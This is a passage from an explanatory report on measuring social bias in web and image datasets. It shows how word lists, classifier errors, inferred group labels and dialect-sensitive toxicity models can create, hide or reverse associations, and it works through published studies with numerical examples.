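Copies of a single picture can create an association in a dataset. Suppose 1,000 pictures have "nurse" in the caption: 400 are copies of one stock photo of a woman, 300 are different pictures of women, and 300 are different pictures of men. Women make up 70% of the pictures, but only about 50% once the duplicates are removed. Both figures are useful, because the first describes what a model trains on and the second shows that one photo is responsible for the imbalance.

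Programs can also measure colour and brightness. For *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets*, Zeng, Yin and Liu (2024) took a million pictures from each of three large datasets and replaced every picture with its average colour. A model trained on these plain squares could identify which dataset a square came from 48.5% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing. The pictures in one dataset, YFCC, were much darker than those in the other two.

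The datasets do differ in their average colours, but Zeng and colleagues make clear that they did not study social bias, and it is hard to see how average colours could reveal it. A dark picture may show a person with dark skin, a person in a black coat, or a street at night. To measure skin colour, a program first has to find the skin, which takes a trained model.

Auditors who want to analyze an image dataset directly usually count words in the alt text, which describes only what its author chose to mention. For example, the alt text for a picture of a woman repairing an engine may be "engine repair service, open Sundays". Counting words would miss the woman, even though an image model trained on the dataset would still be trained on her picture.

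### Why word-list errors differ between groups

Some group words have several meanings and others have only one. Let *p* be the share of matches that really refer to the group, *s* the share of those that contain the content in question, and *f* the share of false matches that contain it. The auditor then observes:

$$\text{observed share}=p\,s+(1-p)\,f$$

In the earlier example of "black" and "dress", *p* was 0.4, *s* was 0.025 and *f* was about 0.317, which gives an observed share of 0.20. The word "Hispanic" has hardly any other meaning, so its *p* is close to 1. If the true share for Hispanic people were also 2.5%, the auditor would observe about 2.5% for them and 20% for Black people, even though the true shares are equal. "White" has the same problem as "black" because it also describes things such as walls and wine. Searching only for "Black" with a capital letter helps with recent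 journalism, where the capital usually indicates people, but it misses most older and informal writing.

If a word list misses half of a group's mentions at random, the group's total halves, but the share of its mentions that appear with particular content stays the same. Misses are seldom random, though, because people tend to name a group when they think it is worth remarking on. Writers often leave out that a politician is white or that a married couple is heterosexual because they expect readers to assume it.

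Díaz and colleagues' results for LAION-400M may be an example. Their topic classifier mostly assigned pornographic topics to text containing terms for heterosexuality. The dataset presumably contains many ordinary pictures of husbands and wives, but the people who captioned them had no reason to use the word "heterosexual". The captions that do use it are a small and unusual sample, so the list of terms gives a false picture of heterosexual people.

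Two terms for the same people can also appear in different kinds of text. In the same dataset, the main topics for "transgender" were LGBT, social issues and discrimination. The main topics for "transsexual", which Díaz and colleagues call generally derogatory, were sexual. An auditor who searched only for "transsexual" would conclude that the dataset shows trans people mainly in pornography, while one who searched only for "transgender" would miss the pornography. A word list written today may also lack terms that were normal when the text was written. Dodge and colleagues estimate that 92% of C4's pages date from 2011 to 2019.

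The number of available words also varies between groups. After checking, Görge and colleagues had 83 words for young people and 81 for old people but only 19 for the middle-aged, because words such as "parent" fit several ages. For religion they had 75 words for Islam, 53 for Christianity and 18 for Buddhism. They did not divide each group's count by the length of its list, arguing that English has more Christian than Buddhist vocabulary. This seems right for totals, since dividing would lower the figure for a group with many rare names. But the lengths also reflect which words GPT-4.1 suggested and one person accepted, and a count without "parent" will miss many middle-aged people.

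Adding words to a pronoun list cannot fill all of its gaps. A word count cannot distinguish singular "they" from plural "they". Newer pronouns such as "xe" are easier to search for, though "Xe" is also the chemical symbol for xenon. People who write about themselves mostly use "I", which has no gender. Gadhia and colleagues rejected pronoun counting for the stories their models wrote because 15.9% were in the first person and had no gendered pronouns. Diaries, reviews and forum posts have the same problem, so pronoun counts mainly describe people whom others write about.

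## How classifier errors change a measured association

An auditor comparing the text about two groups wants to know what share of each group's documents is truly toxic, but a classifier gives only the share that it flags. Let *p* now stand for the true share. The classifier flags toxic documents at a rate equal to its sensitivity. It also flags some of the harmless documents, which make up 1 − *p* of the total, at its false positive rate. The flagged share *q* is the sum:

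$$q=\text{sensitivity}\times p+\text{false positive rate}\times(1-p)$$

An auditor can use this formula to work out when errors weaken an association and when they create one. The numbers in the examples below are invented.

### Equal errors shrink a real difference

Suppose 2% of the documents that mention group A and 4% of those that mention group B are toxic. The classifier has a sensitivity of 80% and a false positive rate of 2% for both groups.

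| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| **Truly toxic** | 2% | 4% |
| **Correctly flagged** | 80% × 2% = 1.60% | 80% × 4% = 3.20% |
| **Wrongly flagged** | 2% × 98% = 1.96% | 2% × 96% = 1.92% |
| **Flagged share** | 3.56% | 5.12% |

The true ratio between the groups is 2, but the flagged ratio is only 1.44, mainly because false positives add almost the same amount to both groups' rates. Without false positives, the classifier would flag 1.6% of one group and 3.2% of the other, and the ratio would still be 2, even though it misses a fifth of the toxic documents. When there are false positives, these misses lower the ratio a little further, from 1.49 to 1.44.

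The gap in percentage points shrinks as well. Subtracting group A's formula from group B's gives:

$$q_B-q_A=(\text{sensitivity}-\text{false positive rate})\times(p_B-p_A)$$

Here the flagged gap is 78% of the true gap of 2 points, or 1.56 points. When the error rates are the same for both groups, equal true shares give equal flagged shares. If the sensitivity is also higher than the false positive rate, as it is for any useful classifier, the group with the larger share of toxic text also has the larger share of flagged text. However, the errors can shrink a small difference until it is too small to detect.

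### Unequal errors create a difference

Suppose that 2% of the documents about each group are toxic and the classifier's sensitivity is 80% for both, but it wrongly flags 1% of the harmless documents about group A and 3% of those about group B. It flags 1.6% + 0.98% = 2.58% of the documents about A, and 1.6% + 2.94% = 4.54% of those about B. The auditor finds toxicity 1.76 times as common in documents about B, although the true rates are equal. The auditor would not notice this error from the classifier's accuracy, which is 98.6% for A and 96.7% for B.

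The false ratio is this large because toxic documents are rare. When 98% of documents are harmless, raising the false positive rate by one percentage point adds 0.98 points to the flagged share, while lowering sensitivity by one point removes only 0.02. If half the documents were toxic, the same error rates would give flagged shares of 40.5% and 41.5%, a ratio of 1.02. Much of what auditors look for is similarly rare, such as the images tagged unsafe for work in LAION-400M.

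Unequal errors can also hide or reverse a real difference. Suppose 2% of the documents about group A and 4% of those about group B are toxic, but the false positive rate is now 3% for A and 1% for B. The classifier flags 4.54% of the documents about A and 4.16% of those about B, so A appears to have a slightly higher share of toxic documents, although its true share is half of B's. If the false positive rate for B were 1.4%, the flagged shares would be almost identical and the auditor would report no association.

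### Errors in the group label

Mislabelling the people has similar effects. Suppose 10% of the images in a dataset have crime-related captions, and half the people are women both in those images and in the rest. A gender classifier labels 5% of men as women in both groups. It labels 20% of women as men in the images with crime-related captions, perhaps because those images tend to be darker, but only 5% in the rest.

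In the images with crime-related captions, the classifier labels 95% of the men and 20% of the women as men. These are 47.5% and 10% of all the people in those images, so the measured male share is 57.5%. In the other images the errors cancel out, and the measured share is 50%. The baseline for the whole dataset is therefore 0.1 × 57.5% + 0.9 × 50% = 50.75%. The relative change is 57.5% / 50.75% − 1, or +13%, even though men and women are equally common in both groups of images. The classifier still labels 94% of people correctly. An auditor could find the problem only by checking the classifier's errors separately in the images with crime-related captions.

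Classifier errors weaken real associations even if the error rates do not vary with the content, and the effect is largest for small groups. For example, if a group makes up 2% of the people in a dataset, a classifier that recognises 90% of its members and wrongly labels 2% of everyone else will apply the label to 3.76% of people. Just over half of those people will not belong to the group, so content that is unusually common around real members will look much less unusual.

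Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, measured both effects with car insurance prices. They used the records of 1.85 million North Carolina voters who had reported their own race. They also guessed each voter's race from name and place of residence, much as US regulators have done to test lenders for discrimination. The guesses were right for 81% of voters, but more than a fifth of those guessed to be Black had described themselves as white.

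By reported race, Black voters faced average premiums $2.66 a month higher than white voters. To isolate the dilution, Xin and colleagues gave every voter the average premium of their reported group and then compared the guessed groups. The gap fell to $1.71. But when they compared the guessed groups using each voter's originally assigned premium, the gap was $3.42, 29% higher than the gap by reported race.

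This probably happens because the guessed race and the premium both depend on where a person lives. The method tends to assign people to the largest racial group in their area, so it misses many Black voters in mostly white areas. The voters it does label Black are concentrated in mostly Black areas, where premiums were higher. For Hispanic voters, the guesses made the gap slightly too small ($3.32 instead of $3.55), so one method can exaggerate the result for one group and understate it for another in the same audit.

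A gender classifier that relies on a photograph's setting could cause the same problem. If it labels unclear figures in workshops as men, its errors will depend on the content the auditor wants to compare with gender.

### One model for both labels

Auditors sometimes use one model to label both the person and the content, for example by asking a vision-language model whether the person is a woman and whether the scene is violent. The model may then get both labels wrong on the same images.

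Suppose a dataset has 50,000 images of women and 50,000 of men, and 2% of each group are violent. The model labels 95,000 clear images perfectly. In the other 5,000, which are blurred, it labels every person a man and 20% of the scenes violent, regardless of what they show. The auditor then counts 47,500 women, 950 of them in violent scenes (2.0%), and 52,500 men, 1,950 of them in violent scenes (3.7%). Men appear 1.86 times as likely as women to be in a violent scene, entirely because of how the model labeled the blurred images.

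Checking each label separately would not reveal this. The model labels 5% of women as men whether or not the scene is violent, and it labels 1% of harmless scenes as violent whether they show men or women, so both labels would pass a test for equal error rates. The auditor would have to check the two labels together on each image.

Epidemiologists know this problem from surveys. *Work-life conflict and associations with work- and nonwork-related factors*, a Swiss study, acknowledges that people who exaggerate both their conflicts and their illnesses can create a false association between the two, and that measuring the two from different sources would greatly reduce this risk. An image audit would do this by using two separately trained models. This probably helps less than in a survey, because a blurred picture is hard for both models.

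### The belief that errors only weaken findings

Classifier errors do not always weaken a measured association, though many researchers assume they do and so treat them as a reason to trust a positive result. The European Food Safety Authority's *Scientific Committee guidance on appraising and integrating evidence from epidemiological studies* gives the usual rule that errors reduce the measured effect, "with some exceptions", when they are equally likely in the groups being compared. *Addressing Bias in Responder Analysis of Patient-Reported Outcomes* adds that the errors must also be independent of other errors. The errors on the blurred images do not meet this condition.

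Classifier errors that are equally common for men and women can also exaggerate an association when the comparison is between websites or countries instead of individual items. Suppose women make up 10% of the people pictured on one site and 30% on another, and cooking captions are 4 percentage points more common on the second. Cooking captions then increase by 0.2 points for each extra point in the share of women. A classifier that mislabels 10% of each gender will put the female shares at 18% and 34%. This narrows the gap between the sites from 20 points to 16, so the same 4-point difference in cooking captions now implies an increase of 0.25 points, a quarter more than the true figure. *Bias magnification in ecologic studies* describes this effect in studies that compare the averages of whole populations.

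TeBlunthuis and colleagues say it is a common misconception that classifier errors only make associations look weaker. This is true for a simple linear comparison of two variables with random errors. In a regression with several variables, or in the logistic regressions common for yes-or-no outcomes, even random errors can make an effect look larger than it is. Errors related to the other variables can bias the estimate in either direction. In one of their simulations, a classifier with 74% accuracy made errors that depended on the outcome, and the estimated effect had the opposite sign to the true one.

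TeBlunthuis and colleagues tested Perspective on 448,000 news-site comments, where its errors correlated weakly with the disclosure of race or ethnicity. Up to ten people had rated most of the comments for toxicity and disclosure, and the researchers took the majority view as correct. They then ran two logistic regressions, one with the human toxicity labels and one with Perspective's.

The first regression estimated how the disclosure of identity related to toxicity and to the number of likes a comment had received. With the human labels, likes were associated with disclosure even after controlling for toxicity. This association disappeared with the labels from Perspective, a classifier with 92% accuracy, so a researcher using those labels would have missed it. The second regression estimated how toxicity related to likes and disclosure. Likes had a small negative effect with Perspective's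 labels but no detectable effect with the human labels, so the same researcher would have reported an effect that the human labels did not support.

Both mistakes concerned likes, although the correlation between likes and Perspective's errors was only 0.007. A regression estimates the effects of several variables together, so errors related to one variable can distort the estimate for another. The false effect was small, and it was detectable partly because there were so many comments. Audits of web datasets use even larger samples, which make a wrong estimate look more certain without removing the systematic error.

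The human labels could also be biased, if raters were more likely to call a comment toxic when it mentioned race. In that case the comparison shows how far Perspective differed from its raters, and both could be wrong. The comparison may also overstate how well Perspective would work in dataset audits, because the classifier was developed for online comments and TeBlunthuis and colleagues note that it performs much worse on news text.

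Researchers have rarely accounted for such errors. TeBlunthuis and colleagues examined 48 published studies that used text classifiers. They found that 85% reported a performance measure, 19% explicitly mentioned misclassification, and one study corrected for it.

#### Language models as classifiers

Auditors increasingly use general language models for labelling. *Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 such models on 37 labelling tasks from published social science. The study used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses about whether a label was more common in one set of texts than in another, such as texts by men and texts by women. Audits of social associations make the same kind of comparison. The study counted a conclusion based on a model's labels as wrong if it differed from the conclusion based on human labels.

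GPT-4o, the best of the models, found a difference in 26% of the cases where the human labels showed none. Where the human labels did show a difference, GPT-4o missed it in 32% of cases and reversed it in 4%. The smallest models reversed about 16%. Completely random labels missed 93% of the real differences and produced a false one in only about 8% of cases, much as the common belief predicts. The language models' errors were evidently not random, and on several tasks some models led to more wrong conclusions than the same amount of random error would have.

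Strong labelling performance gave only limited protection against wrong conclusions. Some tasks with F1 scores above 0.93 still produced them more than half the time. F1 combines sensitivity with the share of flagged items that are correct, and its maximum is 1. Even when a model correctly detected a difference, it often got the size wrong. In these cases, GPT-4o's estimate was within 10% of the estimate from human labels only 2.7% of the time.

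These figures probably overstate the risk for current audits. The models are old, and larger ones made fewer mistakes, although the improvement slowed with size. Baumann and colleagues also count a result as wrong if it falls on the other side of the usual threshold for statistical significance, so a tiny change can make a right answer wrong. Error rates were highest near that threshold but remained substantial far from it.

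Auditors can also go wrong in choosing a model and prompt. In 94% of the cases with no difference, at least one of the combinations tested produced a significant difference. An auditor who tries several classifiers and reports the most striking result can therefore almost always find an association, even where none exists.

### When a more accurate classifier gives a worse estimate

It seems natural to choose the most accurate classifier available. Awasthi, Beutel and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Fairness of Machine Learning Models Under Uncertain and Incomplete Information*, tested this with the UCI Adult dataset, a public set of records on people's work, households and incomes. They first trained a model to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year. Among people who really did, it was right more often for one gender than for the other, by 11.5 percentage points. They then pretended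 not to know anyone's gender, inferred it with seven different classifiers, and measured the gap again. Five of the results were:

| Gender classifier | Accuracy | Measured gap (true gap: 11.5 points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 84.5% | 12.4 |
| Logistic regression, all features | 84.3% | 14.5 |
| Support vector machine | 83.8% | 20.5 |
| Neural network | 83.4% | 10.3 |
| Logistic regression, three features | 82.7% | 12.0 |

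Of the seven classifiers, the least accurate gave the best estimate of the gap. A support vector machine that was about one percentage point more accurate gave the worst, nearly doubling the gap. Small differences in accuracy are therefore a bad guide to which classifier will estimate the gap best, because accuracy measures only how many people a classifier mislabels, and the estimated gap also depends on which people it mislabels. All seven had similar accuracy, so the experiment does not show that a very poor classifier would do as well as a good one.

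Awasthi and colleagues also prove that the most accurate classifier possible can turn a true gap of zero into the largest possible gap. To see how, imagine a dataset in which 60% of the people in kitchens are women and 60% of those elsewhere are men. The people are too small in the pictures for any other clue to help. The most accurate rule is to label everyone in a kitchen a woman and everyone else a man, which is right 60% of the time. Now an auditor applies the rule to the dataset's stock photos, where men and women are in fact equally likely to be in a kitchen. Every labelled woman is in a kitchen and no labelled man is. Tossing a coin for each label would be right only 50% of the time, but would correctly give a gap of about zero. (It would also give zero if there were a real gap, so it is no way to run an audit.)

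If the errors in the group label are unrelated to the content, the measured gap is never larger than the true one. Awasthi and colleagues derive how much of it survives. For two groups of equal size, with error rates *g*₁ and *g*₂, it is:

$$\frac{\text{measured gap}}{\text{true gap}}=\frac{|1-g_1-g_2|}{1-(g_1-g_2)^2}$$

Under the formula, two classifiers with the same accuracy can shrink the true gap by different amounts. If a classifier mislabels 30% of men and 30% of women, the measured gap is 40% of the true gap. If it instead mislabels 60% of women and no men, its accuracy is still 70%, but the measured gap is 62.5% of the true gap, because everyone it labels a woman is one. An auditor measuring an association may thus be better off with a classifier whose error rates differ greatly between the two groups. But the condition is demanding, and it clearly failed in the Adult data, where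 six of the seven classifiers exaggerated the gap.

#### Keeping only confident labels

Discarding people whom the classifier cannot label confidently can make the estimate worse. In *Fairness Under Unawareness*, Chen, Kallus and colleagues (2018) examined about 17 million US mortgage applications for which the applicants' race was known. They inferred race from the racial make-up of each neighbourhood and kept only applicants whose probability of belonging to one group was above a threshold. The inferred labels exaggerated the approval gaps between white applicants and Black or Hispanic applicants. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 increased the share of discarded applicants from 6.5% to 63%, and the exaggeration grew.

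Chen and colleagues explain the mechanism with two imaginary neighbourhoods of 100 people each. In the rich one, 70 people belong to racial group A and 30 to group B, and the lender approves everyone. In the poor one, the group sizes are reversed and the lender rejects everyone. The true approval rates are 70% for A and 30% for B, a gap of 40 points. A classifier that assigns everyone to the larger group in their neighbourhood produces a gap of 100 points, because its race labels match wealth exactly. In the mortgage data, a high threshold for assigning race kept mainly people from the most segregated neighbourhoods, where race and wealth were hardest to separate. An image auditor who kept only confident gender labels might similarly retain mainly the people who dress most conventionally and appear in the most conventional settings.

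Chen and colleagues propose instead counting each person fractionally, so that someone with a 70% probability of belonging to group A counts as 0.7 of a person in A and 0.3 in B. On the mortgage data, this made the approval gaps too small, because the method gives neighbours the same probabilities, while in most neighbourhoods white applicants were approved more often than their Black or Hispanic neighbours. The bias is at least easier to predict, because it depends only on differences between people whom the classifier cannot tell apart.

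#### What inferred labels leave open

Content can be associated with the true group even when an audit finds no association with the inferred group. *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression* (2026) proves that a score can be completely unrelated to the group a classifier rates most likely and still be related to the true group.

More data of the same kind doesn't solve the problem. *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* (Kallus, Mao and Zhou, 2019) shows that when group membership is only inferred, the available evidence is generally consistent with more than one value for many common measures of disparity. Suppose a classifier labels the people in 100 pictures as women, but 40 of them are men, and 40 of the pictures have violent captions. Those 40 captions could belong to all of the pictures of men or to none of them, and the auditor's counts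 would be the same. To estimate how many do, someone has to look at a sample of the pictures and record both the person's gender and whether the caption is violent.

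## Text labels: toxicity, sentiment, topic and dialect classifiers

To compare how web text treats different groups, an auditor usually splits each document into pieces, finds the pieces that mention a group, has a classifier score them, decides which scores to count, and compares the groups. Udagawa, Zhao and colleagues at IBM did this with more than 3 million English documents from Common Crawl in *Bias Analysis and Mitigation through Protected Attribute Detection and Regard Classification* (2025). They measured *regard*, the attitude a text expresses towards the people it mentions.

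### From a web page to a percentage

Udagawa and colleagues split the documents into sentences and kept those with more than 16 and fewer than 128 tokens. This removes menu items and other fragments, but also many insults that are too short, such as their own example of toxic text, "White people are racists".

They then searched for 97 keywords in ten classes, including race, nationality, religion and disability. A keyword search alone would count "Asian cuisine" as a mention of Asian people and "blind date" as a mention of blind people. To avoid this, they trained a model for *word sense disambiguation*, which means working out which meaning a word has in a given sentence. The model takes the sentence, the keyword and a short definition, such as "a person of asian race/ethnicity", and predicts whether the keyword has that meaning. The audit excludes sentences where the model predicts that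 it doesn't, such as one about Asian cuisine.

Mixtral-8x22B, an open-weight language model, labeled 1,000 sentences per keyword for whether the keyword referred to a person. Running a model of that size on every sentence would be slow, so Udagawa and colleagues trained a much smaller one, RoBERTa, on these labels. Agreement between the two models averaged 0.59 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance level and 1 is a perfect match. People also labeled sentences for a few keywords, and they agreed with each other and with the models about equally well (0.56 to 0.70). The small model is therefore close to human performance, partly because humans often disagree about these labels. It still performed poorly on several keywords, so some groups' sentences contain more false mentions than others'.

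A second RoBERTa model classified the regard in the remaining sentences as positive, negative or neutral. It was trained on 50,000 sentences per keyword that a smaller Mixtral model had labelled. A sentence about the first Asian baseball player to achieve some feat is positive, one about Asian consumers liking spicy flavours is neutral, and one about an "Asian match-fixing gang" is negative.

A three-way classifier like this normally assigns whichever label scores highest. With a toxicity classifier, the auditor has to choose a threshold, and that choice can create a difference between groups. In *How AI Fails*, Ghimire (2025) gave toxic-bert, a toxicity classifier that anyone can download, two sentences about a man pointing a gun at a woman. The sentence with a Christian man scored 0.68, and the one with a Muslim man scored 0.90. A threshold of 0.7 flags only the sentence about the Muslim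 man, while 0.5 flags both and 0.95 flags neither.

In the last step, Udagawa and colleagues compared up to 100,000 sentences per keyword. Among the seven race and ethnicity keywords, "white" had the largest share of negative regard, at over 20%.

### What negative regard includes

The instructions to Mixtral classed descriptions of illegal activity as negative regard, so an accurate report of a crime by a white man counts as negative regard towards white people. One of the published examples is a news report of an assault by three white men who made racist comments. Writers also seldom mention that someone is white unless it seems relevant, so the 20% comes from an unusual set of sentences and is poor evidence of low regard for white people on the web.

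Udagawa and colleagues also looked for the words most associated with each group. They first calculated how frequent a word *w* is in sentences about group *a*, divided by its average frequency across the groups in the same class. For "arab" this produced mostly names, such as "palestinian" and "syrian", which say little about stereotypes. They then added a second ratio for the regard label *r* and took the smaller of the two:

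$$\text{score}(w,a,r)=\min\left(\frac{p(w\mid a)}{\text{average over groups}},\ \frac{p(r\mid w,a)}{\text{average over labels}}\right)$$

The shares of the three regard labels add up to one, so their average is a third and the second ratio is three times the label's share. Suppose "terrorist" is four times as frequent near "arab" as near the average group, and 80% of the sentences containing both words are negative. The ratios are 4 and 2.4, and the score for negative regard is the smaller one, 2.4. If "syrian" is five times as frequent but only 20% of its sentences are negative, its score is 0.6. To rank highly, a word has to be distinctive to the group and appear mostly in negative sentences.

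Udagawa and colleagues checked the new ranking for 53 nationalities against SeeGULL, a published collection of stereotypes. The new ranking's top 500 words included 47% of the negative stereotypes, compared with 25% when they ranked by frequency alone. For positive stereotypes, the figures were 25% and 16%.

However, some of the top negative words suggest a systematic error. Those for "black" include "fatally", "cops", "breathe", "shot" and "falsely", and those for "iraqi" include "executed", "abuse" and "prison". Many of the sentences probably describe Black people killed by police and Iraqi prisoners who were mistreated. Being shot is not a reason for low regard under the definition given to Mixtral, so the classifier may be mislabeling descriptions of bad events as low regard for the victims. Some of the sentences may describe suspects instead, and an auditor would have to read a sample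 to estimate how many.

The published accuracy cannot show whether the regard classifier confuses being a victim with being badly regarded. Its F1 score was 0.91 over all sentences and 0.82 when every category had equal weight. But two Mixtral models had checked the reference labels, and one of them also supplied the training labels. If both models treat victims as badly regarded, a classifier that does the same will score well. Udagawa and colleagues acknowledge that Mixtral's judgements may be biased and suggest collecting labels from a varied group of people or models.

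Such an error would matter more if developers acted on the labels. Udagawa and colleagues removed negative sentences until those sentences made up at most 1% of each group's total. The word "terrorist" then appeared near "arab" 46% as often as before. The same procedure would remove most reports of police killings that the classifier had labelled negative. The researchers did not train a language model on the rebalanced text, so the effect on a trained model is unknown.

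### Three detectors on the same pages

Two classifiers can report similar totals while flagging different text. Luccioni and Viviano ran three hate speech detectors on the same 5.8 million Common Crawl pages. DELIMIT is based on BERT, a language model that takes word order and context into account, and its developers trained it on Twitter and Reddit posts. HateSonar is a simpler classifier that uses counts of short word sequences and grammatical tags. The third is a list of terms from Hatebase, a crowdsourced collection of hateful expressions.

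Luccioni and Viviano also sorted the pages into three equal groups by *perplexity*, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text. The model was trained on text considered high-quality, such as Wikipedia, so pages that resemble it have low perplexity and count as high-quality. The table gives the share of pages each detector flagged.

| Detector | All pages | High-quality third | Low-quality third |
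|---|---|---|---|
| DELIMIT | 5.24% | 5.77% | 5.66% |
| HateSonar | 4.02% | 3.47% | 5.09% |
| Word list, at least 1 match | 17.78% | 18.95% | 17.19% |
| Word list, at least 3 matches | 6.38% | 6.19% | 8.26% |
| Word list, at least 10 matches | 1.16% | 1.17% | 1.70% |

The two classifiers and the three-match rule each give a total between 4% and 6.4%, but similar totals don't show whether they flagged the same pages. Totals of 5.24% and 4.02% could come from two sets of pages with no overlap, or from one set inside the other. When Luccioni and Viviano read samples, they found that the word list picked up racial slurs, HateSonar also picked up debates about racial supremacy and racist conspiracy theories, and many of the pages DELIMIT flagged were pornography that mentioned violence towards particular ethnic groups. An audit would therefore tend to link ethnic groups with pornography if it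 used DELIMIT, and with political argument if it used HateSonar.

The similarity between the totals also depends on the three-match rule. Requiring ten matches instead of one reduces the word list's figure from 17.78% to 1.16%. Luccioni and Viviano chose three because single matches produce many false positives, but two or five would have been equally reasonable. Longer pages are also more likely to reach any fixed number of matches.

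The choice of detector also affects comparisons between kinds of page. According to HateSonar, hate speech is 47% more common on low-quality pages than on high-quality ones, while DELIMIT finds almost no difference. The word list finds slightly less hate speech on low-quality pages with a one-match rule and 45% more with a ten-match rule. An auditor comparing pages about two social groups could similarly report an association or no association, depending on the detector.

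The word list agreed with HateSonar more than with DELIMIT, which Luccioni and Viviano attribute to the word list and HateSonar both counting words. Some of the agreement may also come from a shared source, Hatebase. HateSonar's training data included a set of 24,783 tweets published in 2017, and Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, explain that the set's creators collected those tweets by searching for Hatebase terms.

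### How a classifier learns to link a group with abuse

Classifiers can learn to treat the name of a group as a sign of abuse. The best-known case is an early toxicity model from Jigsaw, the company behind Perspective. Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, trained it on 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, which people had labelled as toxic or not. The model gave high toxicity scores to harmless statements such as "I am a gay man".

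Dixon and colleagues traced this to the training comments. "Gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments. In a test set from the same source, 9.6% of comments were toxic. If the toxic share was similar in the training comments, about 58% of those containing "gay" were toxic (9.6% × 3 / 0.5), compared with about 6% of those containing "heterosexual". A classifier that labeled every training comment containing "gay" as toxic would then be right more often than not.

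Suppose an auditor runs such a classifier on a new dataset in which no text about gay or straight people is toxic. If the classifier wrongly flags 10% of documents that contain "gay" and 1% of those that contain "heterosexual", toxicity will appear ten times as common in text about gay people. That ratio comes from the old Wikipedia arguments used to train the classifier, not from the new dataset. The auditor would get much the same ratio from any dataset with little real abuse of either group, so finding it in five datasets is no better evidence of a real association than finding it in one.

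A second classifier helps only if it was trained on different data. Detoxify, which Hartmann and colleagues call the most used open alternative to Perspective, was trained on data from three public Jigsaw competitions. Its documentation warns of bias "towards already vulnerable minority groups". Hartmann and colleagues also describe researchers who trained new models on Perspective's scores and then used Perspective to evaluate those models. A model that reproduced Perspective's mistakes would score well on such a test.

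Dixon and colleagues reduced the problem by adding 4,620 harmless passages from Wikipedia articles that contained the affected words. They tested the result on 77,000 sentences made by inserting identity terms into templates such as "I hate all …" and "… people are just like everyone else". The probability that a random toxic sentence scored higher than a random harmless one rose from 0.952 to 0.960, while adding random passages instead lowered it to 0.946. Performance on ordinary comments hardly changed. The method only helps with words that someone has listed, and the templates are much simpler than real text.

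A topic classifier could similarly learn to treat the word "elderly" as a sign that a page is about medicine. An auditor can test for this by replacing "elderly" with "young" in a page about elderly cyclists and checking whether the predicted topic changes.

### Annotators and dialect

Balancing the identity terms does not correct toxicity scores for text that names no group but is written in a group's dialect. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) studies this problem in African American English, a dialect many Black Americans speak. In one example, Perspective scored "I saw him yesterday" at 6% and "I saw his ass yesterday" at 95%, although speakers of the dialect understand both as harmless.

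Sap and colleagues trained a classifier on the same 24,783 tweets used to build HateSonar. Among tweets that annotators had not considered offensive, it labelled 46.3% of those in African American English as offensive, compared with 9.0% of those in English associated with white Americans. On a second dataset, the equivalent rates for the label "abusive" were 26.0% and 4.5%. The first classifier was still more accurate on African American English (94.3%) than on English associated with white Americans (87.5%). Annotators had labelled most of the tweets offensive, especially those in African American English, so a classifier that labelled nearly every tweet in that dialect offensive would usually match the annotators.

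The annotators' judgements were part of the problem. Sap and colleagues had online workers rate 1,351 tweets, giving separate groups different instructions. Workers who saw only the text judged that a tweet in African American English could offend someone in 42.5% of their ratings. The figure was 33.1% for workers who were told the dialect and 30.1% for those asked to consider the author's likely race. About 75% of the workers were white. Some may have changed their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced, but the experiment shows that an auditor's "toxic" label depends partly on the instructions annotators received years earlier.

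Toxicity labels also vary with annotators' beliefs. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) describes a 2022 study by Sap and others in which annotators with stronger racist beliefs tended to see less toxicity in anti-Black language and more in African American English. Their labels would make text about Black people look less hostile and text by Black people look more hostile.

Davidson and colleagues found the problem in more than one dataset. They trained a simple classifier on each of five collections of labelled tweets, then applied all five classifiers to tweets by users who wrote mostly in one dialect or the other. The classifier trained on the collection of 24,783 tweets marked 17.3% of the tweets in African American English as offensive, compared with 6.5% of the others. The one trained on the largest collection marked 17.8% and 8.0% as abusive. In nine of eleven comparisons,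 the classifier applied the label more often to tweets in African American English. One comparison showed no difference, and one, for a very rare "racism" label, showed the reverse.

Neither study established how many of these tweets were truly offensive, so part of the gap could reflect a real difference in offensiveness. Davidson and colleagues tested this by comparing only tweets that contained the same slur or swear word. In most cases the gap shrank but did not disappear.

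The dialect labels also came from a classifier. It learned how word use varies with the racial make-up of the neighbourhoods people tweet from, and it can assign a high probability on very little evidence. It gave one tweet in Ghimire's sample, which reads only "Smh" ("shaking my head"), a 90% probability of being African American English. Sap and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.21 between inferred dialect and being African American among users who had reported their own race.

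Swear words can also affect both the dialect label and the toxicity label. Sap and colleagues list "ass" among the markers of African American English, and toxicity classifiers react to it too. Selecting tweets by inferred dialect may therefore select the ones most likely to be flagged. In their data, the average probability of being offensive was 38.7% for tweets in African American English and 18.5% for white-aligned tweets, a ratio of 2.1. When they used self-reported race instead, it was 20.0% for tweets by African American users and 13.5% for tweets by white users, a ratio of 1.5. The overlap in swear words could be one reason the gap was smaller with reported race. Another reason is that many African Americans do not tweet in the dialect.

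Ghimire's more recent measurement has the same weakness. On 10,000 tweets in each dialect, toxic-bert's average toxicity score was 0.28 for African American English and 0.15 for standard American English. Ghimire assumed that all the tweets were harmless and used the same dialect classifier to label their dialect, so the result is weak evidence of how much of the gap comes from toxic-bert's errors.

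### Comments and web pages

Most of these classifiers were trained on tweets or comments, which differ from web pages. In one of the five collections that Davidson and colleagues used, most of the tweets labelled sexist came from arguments about an Australian television show. A classifier trained on those tweets may mislabel medical articles, court judgments or novels.

Performance can drop even between kinds of short text. Hartmann and colleagues cite a study of tweets by members of the US Congress in which Perspective's F1 score for detecting political incivility was no higher than 0.33 at any threshold. The score was low partly because incivility differs from toxicity, but auditors often use toxicity scores to measure whatever kind of bad language interests them.

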